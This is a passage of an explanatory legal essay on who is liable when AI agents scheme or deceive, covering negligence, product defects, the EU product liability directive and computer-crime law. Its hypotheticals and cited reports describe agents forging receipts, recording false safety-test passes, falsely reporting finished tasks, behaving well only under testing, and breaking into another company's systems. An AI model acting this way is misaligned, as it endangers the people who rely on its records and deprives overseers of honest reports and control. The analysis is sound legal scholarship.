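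These replies work best for dangers that are already well known. By 2026 a developer that doesn't test for deception is ignoring published research, and a victim can argue this. But if an engineer suspects a danger that nobody has written about, the company may be safer from liability if she doesn't look into it. A victim would struggle to show that a reasonable company would have tested for the danger, let alone what the test would have found.

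Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would only partly remove a company's incentive to avoid investigating risks, because evidence that it knew about them could still lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety protocols for some catastrophic risks.

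### Can the AI's own choice break the chain of causation?

The mill must show that proper care would have prevented its loss. This is fairly easy against the bookkeeping service, because checking the bank's records would have shown that nobody had paid the mill. It is harder against the AI company if the mill claims that the company tested too little. The mill would have to show that more tests would have exposed the forgeries, and that the company would then have fixed the model or held it back. The company could answer that a model able to hide forgeries from its user might also have behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test.

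Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that AI systems are so opaque that the link between a developer's carelessness and the harm will often be too hard to prove, and that developers should be liable even without that proof. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often ease the burden of proof once a victim has shown that the defendant was careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

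Even a careless company may escape liability if somebody else's independent act came between its carelessness and the harm. If a garage repairs a car's brakes badly and a thief steals the car to rob a bank, the garage isn't liable for the robbery. Lawyers traditionally call the thief's act a superseding cause, one that breaks the chain of causation.

A defendant has some reason to compare an AI agent to the thief, because the agent chose its own method, broke its instructions and hid what it had done. Yao writes that in such cases the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. A lawyer for the AI company could therefore argue that the company only supplied a model, and that someone or something else later made the decision to commit fraud.

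However, not every deliberate wrong breaks the chain of causation. A watchman who leaves a warehouse unlocked can't blame the burglar, because the lock was there to keep burglars out. According to Open Casebook, the second *Restatement of Torts* denies the defence of superseding cause if the intervening wrong was a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence, or if the defendant was negligent because that wrong was likely. The third *Restatement* drops the term "superseding cause" but reaches much the same results. Its section 34, which Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) quote, applies the section 29 test to harms that "a force of nature or an independent act" also helped cause.

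Courts apply this approach to serious crimes too. According to the Colorado Supreme Court (2024), a lower court in a rescuer's suit against a taxi company reasoned that even an intentional crime doesn't break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected from the company's conduct.

If the bookkeeping service was careless because the agent might deceive someone, the agent is like the burglar, and its deception can't excuse the service. The defence would work only if the deception was unforeseeable, and in that case the mill would probably have failed to prove a breach anyway. It is also hard to call the agent's act independent when one defendant trained the agent and the other put it to work.

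### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred one version of this argument by statute. Civil Code section 1714.46 began as Assembly Bill 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In a California court, neither the AI company nor the bookkeeping service could defend itself by saying that the agent had forged the receipt on its own.

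The section does not affect other defences. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was partly at fault. The AI company could argue that it had no reason to expect forgery after thousands of realistic tests, or that the service had ignored its warnings. The service could argue that the mill should have checked its own bank account before shipping the flour.

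The Senate added these exceptions to the bill in September 2025. TechNet, which represents technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might otherwise exclude any evidence about how the AI behaved. TechNet also feared that the bill would amount to strict liability. In response, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill didn't change the basis for liability, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee said plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims.

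The California Assembly analysis called the bill "largely preemptive". Legislators knew of no defendant who had succeeded by blaming an AI system's autonomy. The Senate committee cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an example of an attempt. Supporters wanted to settle the question before companies spent years testing it in court. Assemblymember Krell, who authored the bill, wanted to ensure that a legal entity would answer for the harm.

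The Assembly analysis also states that the bill seeks to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably. This is hard to reconcile with the final text, which expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A court would probably follow the text and let the AI company argue that it had no reason to expect a forgery, but not that the agent caused the forgery and the company didn't.

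The section's practical effect may be small. Even before the statute, a foreseeable deception wouldn't have broken the chain of causation, and an unforeseeable one can still defeat a negligence claim. The section also creates no new duty to protect the mill from financial loss. Victims benefit mainly because they no longer have to spend time and money arguing over whether software can be an independent cause.

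### When reasonable care isn't enough

Suppose the bookkeeping service installs the software that compares receipts with bank records. By the numbers above, the software still misses five of the agent's forgeries a year. The service could prevent these only by paying staff $500,000 to save other people $20,000, so Hand's test doesn't require it to. If the AI company was careful too, the five victims have no negligence claim against either company. Similarly, Ramakrishnan's developer could buy the most expensive safety programme and still leave a one-in-1,000 chance of a $200 billion catastrophe.

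Weil sees a basic weakness in negligence law. If current science can't predict or prevent a dangerous behaviour, he argues, a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing the model at all can be careless. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid remarked that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground where they can't avoid creating a substantial risk. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

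Ramakrishnan has found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. A developer that admitted releasing a model with a serious danger it could not control would risk punitive damages.

This is a good answer for models that are too dangerous to release, but it doesn't help the victims of a model whose benefits justify the remaining risk. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to outsiders. The mill could still demand payment from the bakery for its flour. The office-supply company's rival had no contract with anyone involved, so if everyone had been careful, its negligence claim would fail and it would bear the whole $350,000.

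## Is a scheming AI system a defective product?

Strict product liability can help some victims who get nothing under negligence law. It makes a company that makes or sells a defective product pay for the injuries and property damage it causes, however careful the company was. American courts generally don't extend it to purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the flour mill or the office-supply company's rival.

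Product liability law could help someone with burns. Suppose an equipment firm sells the bakery an AI agent to run its gas ovens, built on the AI company's model. The agent has to test the gas sensors every morning, shut down any oven whose sensor fails, and bake as much bread as it can. One morning a sensor fails, but the agent records a pass and keeps baking. Leaking gas catches fire, burning a customer and destroying her bicycle. In the AI company's own tests, the model had recorded a false pass after four of 1,000 failed sensor tests.

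The customer bought nothing from either company, but American courts let bystanders bring these claims. She must show that the product was defective.

### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability divides defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle from a sound batch.
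- A design defect affects every unit, because a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk.
- A failure to warn leaves out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

The customer's lawyers would like to call the false pass a manufacturing defect, because then they would not have to show that a better design existed. They could argue that the AI company intended its model to be honest and that this output departed from that plan. But every copy of the model has the same weights, and so the same tendency to falsify results, which looks more like a design defect. The manufacturing defect argument would be stronger if the equipment firm had accidentally installed an early version of the model that had not finished its safety training.

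Product law helps victims of scheming because they don't have to prove that the agent meant to deceive. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to cause failures in AI agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. Several agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. One claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. It is hard to tell from such a report whether the agent was hiding a failure or had missed it, but an oven agent that records a false pass is equally dangerous in either case.

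### What consumers expect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Few people would expect a safety system to record a failed test as a pass, even once in 250 failures.

The AI company might reply that it had published the failure rate. That could lower the expectations of a buyer who read it, but probably not those of a customer waiting for bread. More broadly, ordinary people may not have settled expectations about new technology. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court said consumers know that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight, but they can't judge from everyday experience how well its frame should withstand every kind of crash. The false pass is more like the exploding car. In a dispute over how often a sales agent should ask for permission,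 everyday experience is less of a guide, as with the frame, and a court would probably apply the risk-benefit test instead.

### What would count as a safer design?

The risk-benefit test compares the danger of a design with its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. It resembles Learned Hand's test for negligence, but the court judges the product instead of the company's conduct. The 1998 Restatement requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. California law is more favorable to victims because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

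AI companies can argue that nobody knows how to design a safer alternative. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a generative model makes the choices it does.

But a safer design doesn't have to change the model. Suppose 10,000 bakeries use the oven agent and each has one failed sensor test a year. At the rate in the AI company's tests, the agent would hide 40 of those 10,000 failures. If one hidden failure in 20 causes a fire and each fire costs $500,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year, or $100 per bakery.

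The equipment firm could wire each sensor directly to a valve that cuts off the gas whatever the agent records. If the valve costs $30 per bakery per year and prevents 95% of the fires, the firm would spend $300,000 a year to prevent $950,000 in losses. Retraining the model might cost $2 million a year and halve the number of false passes, which would prevent only $500,000 in losses. The customer therefore has a much stronger case about the missing valve than about the training.

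The result could change for a model with many other uses, because retraining might also prevent forged receipts and stolen bids. The customer could also point to a competing model that does the same work and falsifies fewer results. Ten of the 12 models in Lynch and colleagues' simulation never acted covertly, which suggests that a model can be capable without acting covertly. But the competing model would have to be about as useful, and its lower rate would have to hold outside tests. A model penalised in training for each false pass that testers catch could learn to falsify results only when nobody is testing it.

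Some agents may have no safer design that preserves what makes them useful. A court applying the risk-benefit test must then decide whether such an agent is worth having at all, and courts rarely find a whole type of product defective. A developer could probably defend a general-purpose model that deceives one user in a million, even though each deceived user could claim that the model failed.

### Would a warning be enough?

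A useful warning to the bakery would state that the agent sometimes records a pass after a failed test and that staff should check the sensors themselves. The customer would also have to show that a proper warning would have prevented the fire, for example because the baker would have checked the sensor that morning.

In California, manufacturers must warn of dangers that they knew of or could have known of from the best available science. The AI company knew its test results, so it would struggle to deny that it knew of the danger. Even a good warning might not excuse a bad design. A manufacturer that warned of a fire risk in its manual could still be liable if a $30 valve would have prevented the fire.

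### Is software a product at all?

All of this depends on whether an AI agent is a product. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, or anything else that people distribute and use in a similar enough way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a Minnesota law journal article, notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, so it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models.

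Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The court distinguished earlier cases that had treated aviation charts as products, comparing the charts to a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to do what its designers intended. An oven agent is more like a compass than an encyclopedia.

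The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app, mostly ones imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. As Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains, the company argued that strict liability didn't apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good.

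In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She therefore treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its defects, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes two earlier cases that Judge Conway compared. One court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case about a Lyft driver who hit someone. Another had held that the video game *Mortal Kombat* was not a product when a mother blamed it for inspiring a player to stab her son.

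Conway also accepted the failure-to-warn claim, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

The ruling on Google matters for any company that supplies a model to others. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), a component's maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying model and the computing infrastructure that the app needed. Conway held that this was sufficient at that stage, though publishing similar technology would not have been. By the same reasoning, the burned customer could sue the AI company as well as the equipment firm.

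Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and the complaint cited Google's internal research into the dangers of its own chatbot model. A developer with a file of falsified sensor tests could face a similar claim over another company's wrongdoing, but only if it had also given that company substantial help.

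*Garcia* is persuasive, but it is a weak precedent. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so nobody proved that the app was defective or caused the death. Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, so no appeal court or jury reviewed the claims.

In 2023 the California judge overseeing a large group of social media cases held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed. A federal judge handling similar cases declined to classify whole platforms and considered each disputed feature separately. This approach suits AI agents well because a court could treat an agent's ability to edit its own test record as a product feature without deciding whether everything the agent writes is a product.

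Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. The bill would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

### The ChatGPT cases in California

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* brought together 12 lawsuits against OpenAI from around California as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431). They include the case of Adam Raine. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn.

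The families who asked for their lawsuits to be coordinated allege that ChatGPT made vulnerable people dependent on it. They blame its human-like mannerisms, its tendency to agree with whatever the user said, and its memory, which stored intimate details. They also say OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing. OpenAI supported coordination, but its filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", which could support an argument that product liability doesn't apply.

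The order paused challenges to the complaints until a judge took over the coordinated cases. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* stresses that the order did not address the merits, and the other rulings reported so far don't settle whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join the coordinated cases.

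Federal courts are hearing similar claims. One suit is over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while a state case over the mother's death continued, because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

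### From harmful conversation to harmful action

These lawsuits are about what chatbots said to people, but the oven agent caused harm by acting, which helps the burned customer in two ways. Her claim doesn't depend on an idea that changed someone's mind, so under the distinction in *Garcia* it concerns a defective app rather than harmful expression. The false record also led to the fire without any human decision in between, whereas OpenAI can argue that a user or a gunman made the final choice.

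One part of the reasoning carries over less easily. Garcia complained about features that people had chosen, such as making chatbots imitate human speech, but nobody chose to make the oven agent falsify tests. The customer would do better to challenge choices that people did make, such as letting one system run the oven, test the sensors and write the safety record.

For most victims of AI agents, the biggest obstacle to a product liability claim is the kind of loss they suffer. The families in the chatbot cases are suing over deaths and psychological injuries. A hacked company usually loses staff time, secrets and customers, so it would have to persuade a court that deleted or corrupted files are damaged property.

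This may explain why lawsuits about harmful actions have relied on other laws. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly allege that it misled consumers about safety. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints also mention agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users. Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cited a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The fund and three other groups want a court order against five AI developers and their affiliates, not damages for a defective product.

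### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because its chatbots produced speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but declined at that stage to hold that a language model's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. The free-speech organisation FIRE supported the defendants' unsuccessful request for an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025).

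The First Amendment argument should be taken seriously for chatbots, since a rule that made companies liable whenever a conversation caused harm could also suppress useful or unpopular ideas. It is much weaker for agents, because closing a valve, copying a file and using a stolen password are actions rather than speech. A forged receipt consists of words, but the Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud.

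Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour generally can't sue the network for publishing the post. The defence fits a generative model badly because the company's own system composes the output. Plaintiffs also try to avoid it by suing over a product's design instead of its content. When Meta raised Section 230 again in one of the California social media cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied its motion because it was essentially reopening questions she had already decided (*Minute Order*, 2026).

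An AI company might still try the defence if its agent had followed malicious instructions on somebody else's website, since those instructions came from a third party. But the victim would be suing over what the agent did after reading them, not asking the court to treat the company as the website's publisher.

### The European Union's new directive

American courts are still debating whether software is a product, but the European Union (EU) has settled the question by legislation. Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products, which replaces a 1985 directive, expressly includes software. It covers AI systems whether they run on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and treats their providers as manufacturers. It does not cover free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

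Information is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, instead of the intended two to five minutes. A defendant could make a similar argument about a chatbot's bad advice, but not about a falsified sensor test, which is part of how the oven system works.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product could foreseeably be used, whether it meets cybersecurity requirements, and how any ability to learn after sale affects its safety. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and this description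 of the product comes close to describing a scheming model.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The equipment firm therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that an update it had installed in the spring changed the oven agent's behaviour. The AI company could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component that the firm built into its product.

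EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that go on the market after that date. An oven agent sold in July 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, although a later update that substantially changes it can make it count as a new product. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but national courts must interpret their existing law in line with it as far as they can. A victim therefore has to check whether her country has passed its law and when it takes effect.

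### Evidence and presumptions

The victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to prove. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The burned customer could ask for the AI company's test results and the oven agent's logs. If the company disobeyed the court's order, the court would presume that the product was defective.

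The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Recording a pass after a failed test should count as an obvious malfunction. If the customer has established a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

Another presumption is designed for complicated technology. It applies if the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even with the company's disclosures, and she shows that what she needs to prove is at least likely. She shouldn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a broken pipe would have caused the fire even if the agent had shut the oven down.

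If an agent has falsified or deleted its own records, disclosure can't restore them, but the presumption for complex cases lets the customer rely on other evidence, such as gas meter readings or reruns of the model.

### Risks that science could not have discovered

The directive keeps the development risks defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the Court of Justice held that the state of knowledge means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew or what was usual in its industry.

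The AI company can't use this defence if its own tests found four false passes. If the tests found none because the model recognised them as tests, the company could argue that no available method would have revealed the problem. The customer could answer that published research had already made the danger known, even if nobody could measure it in this model. The company would still have a real argument, because the wording of the defence refers to discovering the defect.

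The relevant period lasts as long as the product stays within the company's control, so a company that runs and updates its model in the cloud may have to keep up with new knowledge after release. If false passes show up in customers' logs in June, the company can't rely in September on the state of scientific knowledge in January. Countries may also exclude the defence, within limits. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the 1985 directive, and the new directive lets countries keep such rules.

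### Who can claim, and for what?

Only individuals, and those who take over their claims, can recover compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination or an invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself to support a claim.

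| Victim and loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| The customer's burns and bicycle | Yes |
| A baker's burns | Yes |
| The bakery's ruined ovens | No, because they are professional property |
| The mill's unpaid invoice | No, because it is a financial loss |
| The rival's stolen bid and lost profit | No, because the rival is a company and its loss is financial |
| A hobbyist's deleted family photographs | Yes, if a product defect caused the loss |

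A company in Hugging Face's position therefore could not claim under the directive, however defective the agents that attacked it, but it could still use national rules on fault or contract. If an agent deleted an individual's personal files during the same attack, that person could claim under the directive. Someone whose private messages were leaked could not recover for the leak alone.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

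A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of these companies. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which roughly means negligence claims. Companies as well as individuals could have relied on it in claims for any loss that national law already compensated. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

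The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category that EU law reserves for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. If a company refused, the court could presume that it had breached its duty of care. The proposal would also have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did or failed to do. Outside the high-risk category, this presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

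Suppose the office-supply company's rival were based in France and could prove that the software firm had carelessly given its sales agent access to old passwords. Under the proposal, a French court might have presumed that this carelessness led the agent to break in, though the rival would still have had to prove its loss. Without the proposal, the rival has to rely on French rules of evidence to connect the carelessness to the loss, while a customer burned by an oven can use the new directive's presumptions.

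## Can anyone be convicted when an AI system does what would be a crime?

The salesman who stole the rival's bid with an old password could go to prison, and the office-supply company could face a fine, as Ticketmaster did. If an AI agent breaks in and steals the same bid, causing the same $350,000 loss, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge.

For most crimes, the prosecutor must prove both an act and a mental element against the same defendant. A man who takes your coat from a restaurant because he thinks it is his own has committed the act of theft without the intent. His friend, who notices the mistake but says nothing because he dislikes you, has ill will but has taken nothing, so neither man is guilty of theft. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that AI systems routinely separate the two elements, because software can carry out the act of a crime but can't have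 a guilty mind.

The mental element comes in grades. American lawyers often use the four in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Take the manager at the AI company who released a model that sometimes forges receipts:

- She acts purposely if she wants it to forge them.
- She acts knowingly if she is practically certain that it will.
- She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
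- She acts negligently if she should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. The departure from reasonable care must again be gross, so this is harder to prove than negligence in a civil case.

Fraud and hacking generally require one of the first two grades. Some offences against life and safety require only recklessness or negligence.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

*AI Gone Rogue*, by three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), summarises several offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, to access one with intent to defraud, or to knowingly transmit code and thereby intentionally cause damage. It is also a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage as a result. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly"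 with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information, because it did not want to punish people who got into a computer by mistake or carelessness.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face had contained it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Justice Department expects its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

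Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified about the attack to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He said that if you took any of the long reports on it and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm's substitution shows how much criminal liability depends on intent. An employee who wrote that Hugging Face was outside his task and then broke in would have recorded his own intent, but the same words from an agent prove nothing about what any human intended. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm also said autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal statutes that traditionally depend on human intent. He was speaking generally, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a clear example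 of such a statute.

### Whose access was it?

On 4 August, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled on whether an AI agent can break the Act. Perplexity's web browser includes an AI assistant that can enter a user's Amazon account and shop there. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant so that Amazon could block it. In March a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. She thought Amazon's refusal mattered even if users had given permission (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)).

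The appeals court lifted the order. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted on Eric Goldman's blog). The court found that the users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers through this tool.

This makes it hard to argue that the agents themselves supplied the intent for the Hugging Face attack. It also helps a developer whose customers run its agents. If the sales agent steals a bid, the AI company can say that any access was the office-supply company's or the software firm's. OpenAI can't make this argument because it ran the agents itself, so a prosecutor could argue that the agents' access was OpenAI's.

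The prosecutor would still have to prove intent. Perplexity's users had sent the assistant to Amazon, but nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. If a robot lawnmower rolls through a gap in the hedge into the neighbour's garden, its owner has not intentionally trespassed. The ruling also concerned only a preliminary order in a civil case, and the court did not have to consider an agent that had left its task.

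### When does a company know enough?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks companies can no longer claim ignorance when their agents hack somebody. The first company this happened to could say it didn't know its agents could do that. After several such incidents, he argues, a company that lets it happen again is at least acting knowingly.

By July 2026, OpenAI's staff had twice seen agents reach the internet, but had not seen them attack an outside company. That is much better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, because being aware that something can happen is far from being practically certain that it will.

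The argument is stronger when large numbers make some crime almost inevitable. A developer that expects 4,000 forgeries a month is practically certain that its model will forge something. But a firm that builds skyscrapers for decades may be practically certain that a worker will eventually die on one of its sites, and we don't usually say that it knowingly killed him. Courts are likely to be just as reluctant to treat a statistic about a whole business as knowledge of a particular crime. They might be less reluctant if the company could have stopped the forgeries cheaply but preferred to keep the income.

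Cohen and colleagues would rely on recklessness instead. They argue that a company may be reckless if it switches off a model's safeguards, assigns it to exploit software flaws and leaves it even a restricted internet connection. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and done damage without further direction from him. In a 2021 civil case, a judge accepted that car owners had adequately alleged intent against Porsche after a remote software update caused damage the company had not intended.

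Neither case solves the problem of intentional access, because Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche chose to send its update to the cars. OpenAI was trying to contain its agents, though its safeguards were poor. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post about the attack, objects that "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." The Act's recklessness offence covers people who were reckless about the damage, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally.

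The answer would change if an engineer had noticed the agents inside Hugging Face and kept them running to see how far they got, because from then on a human would have wanted the access to continue.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order can lead to more investigations of criminals who use AI, but it can't remove any element of the offence that prosecutors must prove.

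### Hallevy's three models

The debate about crimes by AI systems is older than language models. In 2010 the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy set out three models of criminal liability that later writers have used or argued against:

1. *Perpetration via another.* The AI is an innocent instrument, and the guilty party is the programmer or user who exploits it. In one example, a programmer designs a factory robot to burn down the factory at night.
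2. *Natural and probable consequence.* The programmer or user didn't want the crime but should have foreseen it as a likely result. Hallevy imagines an autopilot that has orders to complete a mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, it treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him.
3. *Direct liability.* The AI itself is guilty if it does the act and has whatever internal states the offence requires. Knowledge could consist of receiving and processing information, and intent could consist of having a goal and acting on it.

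The first model rests on an old doctrine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a study mainly of English law, illustrates it with the example of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. Because she didn't know the apple was poisoned, she was innocent, and Saunders was guilty of murder.

By the same reasoning, a bakery owner who orders an agent to forge a receipt is guilty of the fraud, although the agent writes the document. The doctrine can also protect people an agent hires. Krook imagines a user who tricks an agent into organising a terrorist attack. The agent pays separate strangers to buy fertiliser, rent storage space and get tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, and a stranger who does only one doesn't know about the attack. A stranger who knows the plan isn't protected, even though no court can convict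 the agent that hired him.

This model requires a guilty person who uses the AI as an innocent instrument, so it doesn't work when the honest bakery owner's agent forges the receipt. It usually won't work against the AI company either. According to Just Security, an online law journal, helping with a crime generally requires a specific intent to further it, which is difficult to prove against the developer of a tool with many legitimate uses.

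Hallevy's second model covers two situations. In one, the programmer or user was merely careless and can be guilty only of an offence that requires no more than carelessness. In the other, a user plans one crime and the agent commits another. Suppose a dishonest bakery owner orders a forged receipt, and the agent also hacks the mill's payment system so that nobody will check the receipt. Under older English cases that Krook cites, she would be responsible for the hacking if she foresaw it as a possibility. But in 2016 the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* that foresight is only evidence of intent, so a jury would have to find that she intended to assist or encourage the hacking. Some American states still apply a version of the older, harsher rule. These rules on further crimes don't affect the honest owner, who planned no crime.

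Under the third model, no human has to be guilty, but a court must be able to put the AI on trial, which would require changing the AI's legal status.

### Can a prosecutor convict the company?

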